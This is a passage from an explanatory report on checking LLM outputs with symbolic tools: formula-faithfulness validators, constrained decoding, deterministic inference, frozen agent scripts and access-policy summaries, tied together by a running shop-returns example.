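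This works only if there is a second formula to compare with the first, because the solver has nothing to check a single formula against, however wrong it is. Existing validators differ mainly in what they compare the model's formula with.

A sentence can also have more than one faithful translation. In *FOL-Proof*, Clark and Katz (2026) note that "Every student read a book" may mean that all the students read the same book or that each read a possibly different one. They count a formula as faithful if it matches at least one reading that people would accept. They also cite an audit of formalization datasets in which up to 48% of the sentences had several legitimate readings, so comparing a formula with a single reference answer can reject a faithful translation.

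### How often valid formulas are wrong

In early measurements, translations were valid far more often than they were faithful. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026) reports that on one benchmark only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into a formal language for planning problems had the right meaning. The benchmark is probably Planetarium, from 2024, in which case the figures describe older models.

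Clark and Katz measured how often valid formulas have the wrong meaning, using long sentences they had generated. Three small models translated the sentences into first-order logic, a formal language with terms for "every" and "some". Of the 3,000 translations, 1,712 were valid and 692 were right, so about 60% of the valid formulas had the wrong meaning. On three older tests with simpler sentences, 66% to 74% of the distinct translations were right. The models date from 2024 and have at most about 7 billion weights. Leading models would probably make fewer mistakes, but Clark and Katz tested none.

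### Asking a model to judge

The simplest validator is another language model, which reads the sentence and the formula and decides whether they match. Clark and Katz tested this on LongFaithCheck, a set of 2,000 long sentences, each paired with a formula. Half the formulas are correct. Each of the others differs from a correct one by a single change, such as a missing condition, an added "not" or a reversed "if".

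The best judge, Qwen2.5-7B, accepted 98.8% of the correct formulas but rejected only 49.9% of the wrong ones. A majority vote of three models rejected 26.8% of the wrong ones, because the other two models, which rejected 29.3% and 5.0% on their own, often outvoted Qwen. On two of the tests with simpler sentences, Qwen rejected about 98% of the altered formulas, but on one of those tests it also rejected a fifth of the correct ones.

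The acceptance rates alone do not show how far to trust a formula that a judge has accepted. Let *p* be the share of formulas that are correct beforehand, *a* the share of correct formulas that the judge accepts, and *r* the share of wrong formulas that it rejects. Of all the formulas, the judge then accepts a share *p*·*a* that are correct and a share (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*) that are wrong. The share of accepted formulas that are right is

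*p*·*a* / (*p*·*a* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*))

The three small models translated 692 of 3,000 sentences correctly, so *p* = 0.231. With Qwen's rates of *a* = 0.988 and *r* = 0.499, only about 37% of the accepted formulas would be correct. The 37% figure is illustrative, because *p* comes from the models' own translations while *a* and *r* come from deliberately altered formulas.

Qwen did even worse when it judged the 3,000 translations themselves. It accepted 357 right formulas and 1,408 wrong ones, so only 20% of those it accepted were right, compared with 23.1% of all the translations before any checking. If it had accepted every valid formula and no others, 40% would have been right. Only 1,020 of the valid formulas were wrong, so at least 388 of the wrong formulas Qwen accepted were invalid.

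The formula also shows what would help. This table keeps *a* at 98.8% and gives the share of accepted formulas that are right:

| Correct beforehand | Judge rejects 49.9% of wrong formulas | Rejects 90% | Rejects 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23.1% | 37% | 75% | 97% |
| 70% | 82% | 96% | 99.6% |
| 95% | 97% | 99.5% | 99.9% |

A translator that is right 95% of the time needs little help from the judge, but a poor translator needs a judge that catches almost every error, and a small model is unlikely to do that.

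### Translating back into English

Another validator translates the formula back into English and compares the result with the original sentence. *VeriTrans* (Liu, Srivastva and colleagues, 2026) did this for 2,100 sets of requirements. It scored the similarity of the two texts by their shared words, giving more weight to distinctive ones, and accepted a formula if the score was at least 75 out of 100.

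The check kept about 68% of the formulas, of which about 94% were correct. Before the check, 94.46% were correct, so discarding about a third of the formulas did not visibly improve accuracy. "Correct" here means only that the solver reached the right verdict on whether all the requirements can hold at once, and a wrong formula can also lead to the right verdict. Liu, Srivastva and colleagues state that their check does not test whether the formula and the text mean the same thing. Shared words are also a poor measure of meaning, since "The shop pays the customer" and "The customer pays the shop" would get a perfect score.

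Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, compare formulas instead of sentences. A model formalizes a rule, translates the formula into English, and formalizes that English. A formal tool then checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they aren't, the system tries to identify the faulty translation step and repairs only that step.

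This check misses an error when the first formula is wrong but unambiguous. Suppose a model leaves out the rule on gift cards and writes "returnable = within 30 days ∨ faulty". The English version would be "Items can be returned within 30 days, or at any time if they are faulty", and formalizing that sentence would give the same formula again. The two formulas match because only the first step uses the original policy.

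Clark and Katz found this pattern when they adapted the method for small models. On ProofWriter, one of the tests with simpler sentences, Qwen's round trip accepted 90.3% of the correct formulas but rejected only 22.0% of the altered ones. On the long sentences it accepted only 4.9% of the correct formulas, presumably because a small model usually made errors in the two additional translations.

A model that compares the back-translation with the original sentence, clause by clause, should detect the missing gift cards. With Qwen, this check rejected 97.6% of the altered formulas on PrOntoQA, another of the simpler tests, and accepted almost all the correct ones. On the long sentences, it rejected 68.4% of the wrong formulas and accepted only 59.1% of the correct ones.

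Round trips may work better with stronger models. Amrollahi and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 on Texas laws about transportation, parks and wildlife. The rules that failed the check drifted in meaning 1.4 to 2.5 times as much as those that passed, measured by whether one sentence follows from another. A failed check is therefore a useful warning, though passing is weaker evidence that the translation is right.

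### Comparing several translations

Amazon Web Services offers a validator for companies whose chatbots answer questions about written policies. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) first described the method in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. A later version of the paper, by An, Bayless and colleagues, explains how the finished service works:

1. A language model translates the policy into formal rules and a list of variables, each with a description in English. The company's experts can correct them.
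2. When the chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the question and answer into a premise and a conclusion that use those variables.
3. A solver checks whether the translations agree. By default, all three must.
4. If they agree, the solver checks the claim against the rules. The claim may follow from them, contradict them, or hold only under further conditions.

In one example, a chatbot wrongly tells a senior citizen that $35.40 is not enough for a park ticket in the low season. The senior price with tax is $35.75, but the park also sells credit at 60 cents on the dollar. The solver found that the senior could get in for $35.34 by buying $15 of credit, even though using credit reduces the senior discount. Claude Opus 4.1 had reasoned about the chatbot's answer and judged it valid.

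An and colleagues tested the system three times on each of 563 answers to questions about policy documents, without expert corrections to the rules. Of the 1,689 decisions, 1,131 were about correct answers and 558 about incorrect or incomplete ones.

| Method | Correct answers approved | Other answers approved | Share of approvals that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One translation and a solver | 317 (28.0%) | 27 | 92.2% |
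| Three matching translations and a solver | 169 (14.9%) | 10 | 94.4% |
| Three matching verdicts from model judges | 366 (32.4%) | 30 | 92.4% |

The paper's main claim is a soundness of over 99%, but it defines soundness differently from logicians. Its measure is the share of all decisions that were not wrong approvals. There were 10 wrong approvals in 1,689 decisions, or 0.6%, so soundness was 99.4%. A system that approved nothing would score 100%. An and colleagues acknowledge that a system can raise its score by abstaining, and explain that their customers want to know how often a conversation ends in a wrong approval. A person who has received an approval would care more about the share of approvals that were wrong, which was about one in 18 (last column of the table).

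Requiring three matching translations prevented 17 wrong approvals but also blocked 148 right ones. The model judges approved more than twice as many correct answers, and their approvals were only slightly less reliable. The solver is therefore a good choice if wrong approvals would do serious harm and a person or another system can handle the many answers it doesn't approve. The chatbot can also use the solver's feedback to revise an answer. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%.

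Many of the system's errors start in the formal policy. An and colleagues describe Ryanair's refund policy, which first rules out refunds for passengers who don't travel on a flight that operated, then allows them in special cases, such as when the airline denies a passenger boarding. The model translated both as absolute rules, which contradict each other when a passenger is denied boarding. The solver detected the contradiction and returned the two rules. The problem resembles order E, except that the airline's text makes clear which rule is the exception.

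After several person-hours of corrections, the system approved 45.5% of the correct answers about this policy, up from 25%, and wrong approvals fell from two to none. The test had only 62 items, and only about a third were kept separate from the correction work, so this is weak evidence that wrong approvals disappear.

If the three translations differ, the system shows two of them, along with a case that fits one but not the other. The shop's owner would need this to settle order E, provided at least one model had chosen a different formula from the rest.

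### Combining rule checks with a model's critique

Some mistakes are visible in the output itself, and simple rules can find them. Mehrotra, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *TEN*, describe a system that turns text copied from a PDF or web page back into a table. A language model drafts the table, and a deterministic checker then looks for signs of damage:

- A column mixes different kinds of values, such as dates and words.
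- One cell contains two numbers, such as "102, 205", which may belong in separate cells.
- Two neighboring cells contain "12" and "345", which may be the two halves of 12,345.
- A cell has an opening bracket but no closing one.
- A row is empty.

The checker also measures how much of the original text is missing from the table and how much of the table does not appear in the text. It raises false alarms, since a correct cell may well contain two numbers. A second language model therefore reads the warnings along with the table, decides which ones matter, and writes instructions for the first model, which then redraws the table. This table shows the share of tables that exactly matched the original:

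| Source of tables | No feedback | Rules only | Critique only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubTabNet (scientific articles) | 17.2% | 21.3% | 22.8% | 61.6% |
| WikiTables (Wikipedia) | 15.2% | 20.4% | 27.9% | 36.8% |
| BrokenCSV (damaged data files) | 60.3% | 68.9% | 72.5% | 81.6% |
| FinTabNet (financial reports) | 12.9% | 20.3% | 18.7% | 21.7% |

The combination did best on all four sets, but the gain varied a lot. On PubTabNet, the combination beat the critique alone by 39 percentage points, while on FinTabNet it beat the rules alone by only about one point. The rules find specific problems that a model may overlook, and the model filters out warnings that would otherwise lead to needless changes.

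A table is easier to check than a formula because every value in the table should also appear in the text, so a program can search for "12,345" in both. Searching the shop's policy won't show whether "¬gift card" is in the right place in the formula. Even for tables, checks like this may miss a number that has moved to another numeric column.

### Checking against an independent grammar

Clark and Katz wanted a second opinion that doesn't come from a language model. Their validator, FOL-Proof, uses the English Resource Grammar, a large set of rules for English that linguists wrote by hand. It checks a model's formula in five steps:

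1. It rejects the formula if it isn't valid, for example because a variable has no "every" or "some" attached to it.
2. The grammar analyzes the English sentence and produces all the structures it allows. For "Every student saw a teacher", one reading has a single teacher whom every student saw, and another allows a different teacher for each student.
3. A deterministic program turns each reading into a formula. It skips readings with constructions it doesn't support.
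4. The system matches names that differ only in spelling or word form, such as "saw" and "see". It doesn't match synonyms.
5. A solver searches for a situation in which the model's formula and the reading have different truth values. If there is none, the two are equivalent and FOL-Proof certifies the formula.

FOL-Proof rejects a valid formula only if it has finished its search and the formula differs from every supported reading. If it runs out of time or reaches a limit on the number of readings, it abstains.

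On LongFaithCheck, FOL-Proof classified all 2,000 formulas correctly without abstaining. It also made no mistakes on about 62,000 correct and altered formulas from ProofWriter and PrOntoQA, but the correct ProofWriter formulas included only those it had already certified. When Clark and Katz gave it all 8,049 reference formulas from ProofWriter, it certified 77.8% and abstained on the rest.

FOL-Proof did almost as well on the models' own translations, agreeing with the reference on at least 99.7% of them in every test. On LongFaithCheck it wrongly certified ten formulas, all because the grammar allows readings that the reference didn't include. Five involved sentences like "Some clerk checked every order". In the reference, one clerk checked them all, but FOL-Proof also accepted a formula in which each order was checked by some clerk, possibly a different one each time. Clark and Katz reasonably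 count this as a legitimate reading.

The other errors are more worrying. In 42 cases on PrOntoQA, FOL-Proof read sentences of the form "As are not B" as "not all As are B". Read this way, "Gift cards are not returnable" would mean only that at least one gift card is not returnable. The grammar permits this reading, but hardly any customer would understand the sentence that way. A list of the meanings a grammar permits can't be used to reliably identify the one the writer intended.

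Clark and Katz also measured the effect on final answers. Small models translated the facts, rules and question of each reasoning problem, and an engine worked out the answer. The table gives the share of questions the system answered and, after the slash, the share of those answers that were right:

| Test | First valid translation | Certified translation if there is one | Certified translations only |
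|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 89.8% / 85.2% | 89.8% / 88.0% | 25.5% / 100% |
| RuleTaker | 96.5% / 88.4% | 96.6% / 96.1% | 70.2% / 100% |
| PrOntoQA | 51.9% / 98.6% | 87.4% / 100% | 56.7% / 100% |

With strict checking, every answer the system gave was right, but it answered only 25.5% to 70.2% of the questions. A single uncertified sentence blocks the whole problem. If each sentence had a 90% chance of certification, independently of the others, a ten-sentence problem would pass only 35% of the time. The less strict policy in the middle column uses an unchecked translation when no certified one exists. It answered far more questions and still improved accuracy on all three tests.

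The score is perfect partly because the ProofWriter questions that passed the strict check were easier than average. The first valid translation already gave the right answer on 92.7% of them, compared with 85.2% of all the questions it answered, and certification removed the remaining errors.

FOL-Proof's verdicts can also help a model correct its formula. Clark and Katz took 500 rejected translations and gave the model up to three new attempts at each. When told only that its formula was wrong, the model repaired 4.8% of them. A short diagnosis raised this to 22.8%, and showing the model the closest formulas from the grammar raised it to 62.6%. In the last case the model could copy a formula, so it is unclear why a system with such a grammar needs the model at all. Where the grammar covers a sentence, the model may contribute mainly by choosing the reading people would expect.

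The results apply to very simple English. The default version of FOL-Proof handles statements about properties and relations, with "every", "some", "not", "and", "or" and some uses of "if". It excludes words such as "may" and "must", pronouns that refer to earlier sentences, and unrestricted relative clauses, and it does not fully handle time. It therefore cannot handle the shop's policy, which contains the phrase "may be returned within 30 days".

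Clark and Katz also adapted FOL-Proof to each test's conventions, with help from a language model, and tried the adaptations on cases from the tests. They created LongFaithCheck themselves, generating its sentences from controlled patterns. These conditions make near-perfect scores less surprising. The model judges were small, and the comparison would probably be closer with leading models.

### Errors that validators share

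Agreement between two translations is good evidence that they are correct only if they are unlikely to contain the same mistake. Suppose each of two models mistranslates 10% of sentences. If their mistakes are independent and take many different forms, the models will hardly ever agree on a wrong formula. But suppose half of each model's mistakes are on sentences that both models mistranslate in the same way. The models then agree on the right formula for about 85% of sentences and on a wrong one for 5%, so about 6% of the formulas they agree on are wrong. Adding a third model with the same weakness leaves that error rate at about 6% and reduces the share of sentences on which all the models agree.

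Models may make the same mistakes because they learned from much of the same text. They may all choose the more common reading of an ambiguous phrase, even if a policy's writer meant the other one. In Amazon's system, the three translations also use the same formal policy, so if that policy omits an exception, all three can agree on a wrong answer. Shared mistakes also limit SCOPE's adversarial checks, which use one model as both adversary and teacher. A hand-written grammar is less likely to repeat a language model's mistakes, but so far checking translations with one works only on simple sentences.

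A person can provide a more independent check, especially by judging concrete cases rather than formulas. If all three models produce formula 2, comparing their translations won't bring up order E. But a solver can generate test cases from a single formula, as Amazon's system does to help experts check a policy. The shop's policy depends on whether the item is a gift card, whether it is faulty, and whether 30 days have passed. These three yes-or-no facts give eight cases, which the owner could review in a minute or two. Two of the cases are faulty gift cards, which would be refused under formula 2. If the owner wants to accept them, the formula is wrong even though all three models produced it.

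## Which parts are repeatable and open to inspection?

Reviewing those eight cases would not show the owner how the program counts the 30 days, because "within 30 days" is already decided in each case. Suppose a model writes the returns program twice, once with "at most 30 days" and once with "fewer than 30 days". On 1 June, the first program accepts the lamp (order D, delivered 30 days earlier) and the second refuses it. Each program is deterministic, but the model can write a different one each time. If the shop had the model write a new program for every order, two customers with identical lamps could get different decisions.

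Developers can make this step more predictable by controlling the model's output format or how the model picks each token, or by storing the finished program.

### Guaranteeing the format

Other software can use a model's output only if it has the expected format, such as JSON, a common notation for labeled data. Grammar-constrained decoding enforces the format while the model writes. Before each token, the software works out which tokens can still lead to valid output. It sets the probability of all the others to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1:

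*P*′(token) = *P*(token) / *Z* for each allowed token

*Z* is the total probability that the model gave to the allowed tokens.

This procedure can distort the model's choices. Suppose the format allows only the answers "Refund due" and "No refund", and each word is one token. For one order, the model would begin with "Refund" 60% of the time and "No" 40%. After "Refund" it would write "denied" 90% of the time and "due" 10%, and after "No" it would always write "refund".

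| Output | Model alone | Valid answers, rescaled as a whole | Constrained token by token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund denied | 54% | – | – |
| Refund due | 6% | 13% | 60% |
| No refund | 40% | 87% | 40% |

Both first words are allowed, so the constraint changes nothing at the first step. But after "Refund" it blocks "denied", which raises the probability of "due" from 10% to 100%. The model alone would refuse the refund 94% of the time, but the constrained system pays it 60% of the time, or every time if it always picks the most probable token. Rescaling the probabilities of complete answers, as in the third column, would avoid this, but Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) explain in *The Format Tax* that exact rescaling is computationally infeasible, so practical methods approximate it. Listing the two permitted answers in the prompt would also help, because the model would then rarely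 start an answer that the constraint blocks.

Researchers have argued since 2024 about whether such constraints harm reasoning. In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam and colleagues reported that models lost accuracy when they had to reason inside a format such as JSON. The company dottxt replied that the comparison was unfair. In 2025, Banerjee and colleagues proved in *CRANE* that a model restricted to a finite set of outputs, with no room to reason first, can solve only problems that a fixed-depth circuit can solve. This result supports letting the model reason freely and constraining only its answer.

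Lee and colleagues separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. They tested six open models on mathematics, science questions and logic puzzles in four formats. Asking for the format in the prompt lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average. Enforcing it lowered accuracy by about 1.6 points more, but raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%. The prompt probably lowered accuracy mainly by making the models write less, since 71% of the formatted answers were shorter than the free-form ones. When the models answered freely and reformatted the answer in a second call, accuracy improved significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened significantly in two.

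Three newer commercial models lost no points on average when the prompt asked for a format, but enforcing the format in software could still lower scores sharply. GPT-5.4-nano lost 59 points on mathematics when the software enforced XML, which marks each part of a text with tags. It filled the answer field with phrases like "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of a result. The older GPT-5-nano didn't have this problem with the same prompt. The XML grammar also banned the characters < and > from the working, so a model couldn't write "*x* > 0" there. That may explain some of the other models' losses in mathematics too.

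*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) defends the technique with a short proof. The constrained probability of the correct answer is its original probability divided by the value of *Z* at each step. No *Z* is greater than 1, so the probability can't fall if the prompt and reasoning stay the same and the format allows the correct answer. The refund example is consistent with this, as "No refund" stays at 40%. But the proof counts "Refund denied" as a wrong answer because of its format. Without the constraint, the shop's software would reject that output and could ask again. With the constraint, the software receives "Refund due" and pays, so a constraint can hide a failure that would otherwise be obvious.

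Nguyen and colleagues tested eleven open models and found that constrained decoding matched or beat unconstrained decoding when the prompt and format were the same. The gains came mostly from constraints that carried information about the answer. For example, when the task was to join the last letters of four names, allowing only four-letter answers raised Qwen3.5-9B's score from 86.8% to 89.9%. Constraining the reasoning was riskier, since forcing models to begin with "Let's think step by step" usually helped but lowered one model's score on competition mathematics by 6.6%.

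Both studies attribute most of the lost accuracy to the prompt. For a task that needs reasoning, it seems safest to let the model generate its reasoning first and constrain only the final answer.

None of this settles how to treat order D, because "at most 30" and "fewer than 30" are both valid code. In *Deterministic Execution Frameworks for Hybrid Symbolic–Probabilistic Computational Pipelines*, Guntupalli (2026) had a model analyze six documents three times each and enforced a fixed JSON structure. The three outputs for each document all differed. The temperature was 0.7, so the model chose each token partly at random, and the JSON structure constrained only the form of the output.

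### Why temperature zero is not enough

Even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most probable token, the same prompt can give different texts, because computers round the results of arithmetic. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1,234 to 1,230, and adding the second 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,238, which rounds to 1,240. Real hardware keeps more digits, but the order of the additions still affects the last ones. When two tokens are almost equally probable, that difference can change which one the software picks, and all the later text builds on that choice.

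A graphics processor does many calculations in parallel, but running a language model normally involves no step that depends on which one finishes first. Repeating the same large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on such a processor gives exactly the same result each time. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* showed that the common explanation for differences between identical runs, that the processor adds up results in whatever order they finish, is mostly wrong.

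The output varies because a server processes each user's request in a batch with other people's requests. To run fast, its software splits up the additions differently for different batch sizes. The server as a whole is deterministic, since the same set of requests would always produce the same set of answers. But a single user can't control who else is using the server, so the output appears to that user to vary at random.

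Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

The remedy was to rewrite the kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the processor, so that they add each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. The disadvantage is speed, because the server can no longer choose the fastest method for each batch. These are some measurements of the extra time:

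| Date | System | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Thinking Machines Lab, first version | 112% (55 seconds instead of 26) |
| September 2025 | Thinking Machines Lab, improved | 62% (42 seconds) |
| September 2025 | SGLang | 34% on average |
| November 2026 | Detent | 4% to 17% |

The third figure comes from LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), which describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, a widely used program for running models. This mode can generate random numbers from a user-supplied seed, so outputs are repeatable even above temperature zero.

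The trend is less smooth than it looks because the models and workloads differ between these tests. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that the deterministic modes of SGLang and a similar program, vLLM, took between 1.67 and 10.3 times as long as normal on larger models and heavier traffic. *CoRun* (2026) reports that kernels of this kind cut the number of tokens a server produces by up to 74%. Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast kernels already add numbers in a fixed order, and that the variation comes from the software switching between kernels as the batch changes. Their system fixes the choice of kernels in advance. CoRun and *BlockLock* (2026) instead control the shape of the batches.

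Variation between runs can affect answers as well as wording. When Xin and colleagues changed only the load on an ordinary server, the answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems changed.

With deterministic inference, the shop would get the same returns program every time it sent the same prompt, as long as the model, hardware and software stayed the same. This guarantee doesn't cover similar prompts, so adding a sentence about gift cards could change "at most 30" to "fewer than 30" in the program. If the model makes that mistake the first time, deterministic inference will reproduce it.

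### Frozen programs

A shop that stores its returns program doesn't need the model to be repeatable. The model writes the program once, somebody checks it, and the shop runs it unchanged on every order. Two customers with identical lamps then get the same decision, and the arithmetic takes almost no compute.

Suh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use*, applied this idea to AI agents that operate a computer with a mouse and keyboard. Such an agent normally plans every click afresh, even if it files the same kind of expense report every week. Their system turns one attempt by the agent into a reusable program:

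1. A model converts the agent's actions into a script. It replaces screen positions with descriptions such as "File menu", which a vision model finds on the screen at run time, and replaces values specific to the task with variables.
2. The script runs several times from a fresh start. Two model judges look for failures, one by examining the final state of the computer and the other by following the steps.
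3. If a run fails, the agent continues from where the script stopped. A coding model then rewrites the script, using the judges' diagnosis and what the agent did.

One task was to make the background of every slide in a presentation blue. The first script pressed Ctrl+A to select all the slides, but the keystroke had no effect and only the first slide turned blue. The final script changed the color directly in the presentation's file, and it worked in all three test runs.

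Suh and colleagues compared the frozen programs with the agent on two benchmarks of desktop tasks, OSWorld (361 tasks) and ScienceBoard (169 tasks in scientific software). The table gives the average success rate for a single run before the slash and the share of tasks that succeeded in all three runs after it.

| Benchmark and model | Agent | Frozen program | Agent's cost per run, relative to the program's |
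|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceBoard, GPT-5.6 Terra | 27.0% / 13.6% | 29.2% / 26.0% | 15 times |
| ScienceBoard, Claude Opus 5 | 38.7% / 29.6% | 48.7% / 42.6% | 65 times |
| OSWorld, GPT-5.6 Terra | 55.9% / 34.6% | 53.6% / 50.4% | 67 times |
| OSWorld, Claude Opus 5 | 74.1% / 68.4% | 72.9% / 72.0% | 217 times |

On OSWorld, the programs succeeded slightly less often than the agent on a single run but more often on all three runs. A program usually repeated its first result, whether it was a success or a failure. In a simpler version of the method, a model converted the agent's attempts into code without the later repairs. With Claude Opus 5 on OSWorld, that version succeeded 46.7% of the time on one run and 45.2% on all three, so its results were very consistent even though it failed more than half the time.

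A program costs *C* to write and *p* per run. If the agent costs *a* per run, the program pays for itself after *C* / (*a* − *p*) runs. For Claude Opus 5 on ScienceBoard, a program cost $5.68 to write and less than one cent to run, while the agent cost $0.52 per run, so the program broke even after about 11 runs. Across the four settings, the break-even point ranged from 3 to 27 runs. The programs were also 3.4 to 5.1 times faster than the agent.

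These savings depend on fairly short tasks. On a harder version of OSWorld, whose tasks take skilled people more than an hour on average, the programs succeeded in all three runs on 16.8% of tasks and the agent on 22.4%. The programs had grown to an average of 970 lines, and they often made mistakes when they recalculated values that the agent had read off the screen.

Guntupalli went further and kept the language model out of the decisions. The system uses 25 explicit rules to find risky clauses in contracts, and a model only explains the findings afterward. In a test with 20 runs on each of 15 documents, the findings for each document were identical in every run, while a model working alone gave an average of 18.3 different outputs per document. That comparison favors the rules because the model wrote free text, so any change of wording may have counted as a different output.

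The rules also made mistakes, raising 14 false alarms and missing 5 clauses on 85 artificial contracts. Some of the missed clauses dealt with attorneys' fees in employment agreements, where the wording didn't match the rule's pattern. Older symbolic systems were brittle in the same way. But rerunning the system reproduces all 19 errors, which makes them easier to investigate than errors that appear only in some runs.

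### When the inputs or the policy change

A frozen program can fail on a new input if the model wrote a value from the first example into the code. A program for processing returns, written on 1 June, might contain that date instead of looking up the current one. To try to prevent this, Suh and colleagues refined each program on variants of its task, then tested it on the original task, which had not been used for refinement. With changed values, such as another date or file name, 22 of 40 programs succeeded in all three runs. With a changed starting point, such as a closed document or an open dialog box, 21 of 35 did. The corresponding counts for AutoRPA, an earlier method, were 15 and 18. Programs that read the changing values from the request succeeded much more often than programs that kept values from the variants.

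Suh and colleagues also had a small model check the screen before each action that would change something, so that a program could stop when its surroundings had changed. In testing, one model let through 17 of the 24 actions it should have blocked. A second model let through only 6, but it interrupted 9% to 25% of correct runs, depending on the setting.

A change of policy is harder to detect, because the old program still runs without errors. If the shop shortens its return period from 30 days to 14, the program will keep allowing 30 days until somebody updates it. Asking a model to rewrite the program is riskier than changing the number by hand, because the model may make other changes that nobody requested. The shop can run both versions on its past orders and check that the decisions differ only where the new policy requires it.

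The shop should also record which version produced each decision. Guntupalli defines the state of a run as the document, the ordered list of rules, the settings and the software version, and these four determine the findings. A shop that stores them can reproduce a refusal months later. If the program uses a language model to answer questions about customers' notes, the shop also has to record which model it used, because the model can change even when the code doesn't. Even with an unchanged model, some verdicts can vary between runs, as they did with SCOPE's frozen programs.

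Frozen code can also supervise an agent that still plans its own steps. In Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues' *interwhen* (2026), a model reads a written policy once and writes programs that check whether an agent follows it. While the agent works, another model call extracts the relevant facts from its reasoning, and the programs interrupt the agent if it breaks a rule. In simulated customer service for a telephone company, this raised Qwen3-30B's task completion rate from 32% to 87%. The facts that the programs check may still be wrong, because a model extracts many of them.

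In a stricter version, the model writes a formal specification of the policy in Lean, then the checking programs, and then proofs that the programs match the specification. When the policy changes, a person has to review the new specification but not the code, which means less reading, though they still have to understand what the specification allows.

### Can people understand the rule?

The trace for the lamp might read "30 days since delivery, 30 is at most 30, accept". Anyone can follow it, and it fully explains that one decision. Understanding the rule is harder, because it means predicting what the program will do with future orders. A person could trace any single step of a 970-line script and still have little idea how it would behave on a new file.

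Access rules for cloud storage show how large this difference can be. Suppose a musician wants the public to be able to download only the songs in one folder and the lyrics in another. One way to write this policy is with one statement that lets everybody read every file and another that denies access to every file except those two groups. Both statements are short, and a denial always overrides a permission. But the reader has to combine a general permission with a double negative to see that the policy is restrictive.

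Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, built a tool, PolicySummarizer, that works out the combined effect:

1. A deterministic program converts the policy into an automaton, a simple abstract machine that accepts exactly the file names the policy allows.
2. It turns the automaton into a regular expression, a compact pattern for matching text. For the musician's policy, this exact pattern has more than 4,000 characters.
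3. A language model rewrites the pattern in a shorter form.
4. An exact program counts the file names that match both patterns and divides by the number that match at least one. If this similarity is below a threshold chosen by the user, the tool shows the exact pattern instead.

The short version for the musician fits on one line and scored a perfect 1.0. The 4,000-character version is just as correct and open to inspection, but hardly anyone could use it. Across 546 policies from Amazon's cloud, the short pattern matched the exact one perfectly in 497 cases and had almost no overlap with it in 27, so short patterns need to be checked against exact ones. Vatsa and colleagues recommend a threshold of 1.0 for important reviews. A lower threshold could be dangerous because a summary can match 99% of the permitted names and still omit the one file that should have stayed private. Even a score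 of 1.0 covers only names up to a fixed length, which was 100 characters for Amazon's policies.

A language model's fluent explanation of a policy turned out to be weak evidence that it understood the policy, though asking for one would be simpler. Vatsa and colleagues had models describe each policy, rebuild it from the description, and describe the rebuilt version. For the reasoning models, the two descriptions were 91% to 96% similar. But when the same models predicted whether the policy would allow or deny particular requests, they were right only 59% to 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model can restate a policy line by line without working out what the lines permit together. The models date from around 2025, and current ones would probably do better.

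Vatsa and colleagues then tested whether the summaries help people. They recruited 41 graduate students and current or former software engineers, who reviewed policies first in their raw form and then with PolicySummarizer. In one task, a policy contained several narrow statements and one that granted access to all the storage. In the other, participants compared two policies that looked different but allowed exactly the same things.

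| Question | Raw policy | With the summary |
|---|---|---|
| What does the policy allow? | 61.0% | 100% |
| Name something it allows outside the reports folder | 70.7% | 85.4% |
| What did the change add? | 43.9% | 95.1% |
| What did the change remove? | 39.0% | 92.7% |

The correct answer to the last two questions was "nothing". Most people who read the raw policies reported changes that didn't exist, presumably because the text had changed. Participants also rated the work as less demanding with the summary than without it (3.3 versus 5.2 on a seven-point scale). The improvement on the second question could be due to chance.

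The main weakness of the study is that every participant saw the raw policy first, so some may have improved only because they were seeing it a second time. Vatsa and colleagues estimated the possible effect by attributing the whole gain on the second question to repetition. At that rate, accuracy on the hardest question would have risen from 39% to about 70%, still well below the observed 93%. They assumed that repetition helps equally on every question. A control group that read the raw policies twice would have provided better evidence. The summary also came close to stating the answers, so the study shows that people can use a correct summary but doesn't show that they came to understand the policy language.

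A summary like this would be most useful to the shop when it compares two versions of its returns program. The programs at the start of this section differ by one "=" sign, which a reviewer could easily overlook. An exact comparison would show that their results differ only for ordinary items returned exactly 30 days after delivery, such as the lamp.

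## Do the strongest models still need a symbolic engine?

A leading model could probably decide correctly whether the lamp can be returned without using a program. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, rarely made a mistake on the rule-based tasks in *Humanity's First Exam*, even without tools. If models keep improving, they might no longer need the exact program beside them, just as they no longer need many other hand-built components. Gary Marcus and Richard Sutton have come to represent the opposing views on this.

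### Marcus and Sutton

Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since the 1990s that neural networks need help from symbols. His 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind* named three things they lacked: operations on variables, so that *y* = 3*x* + 2 works for any *x*; structured representations, so that "horse rides astronaut" differs from "astronaut rides horse"; and a way to distinguish individuals from kinds.

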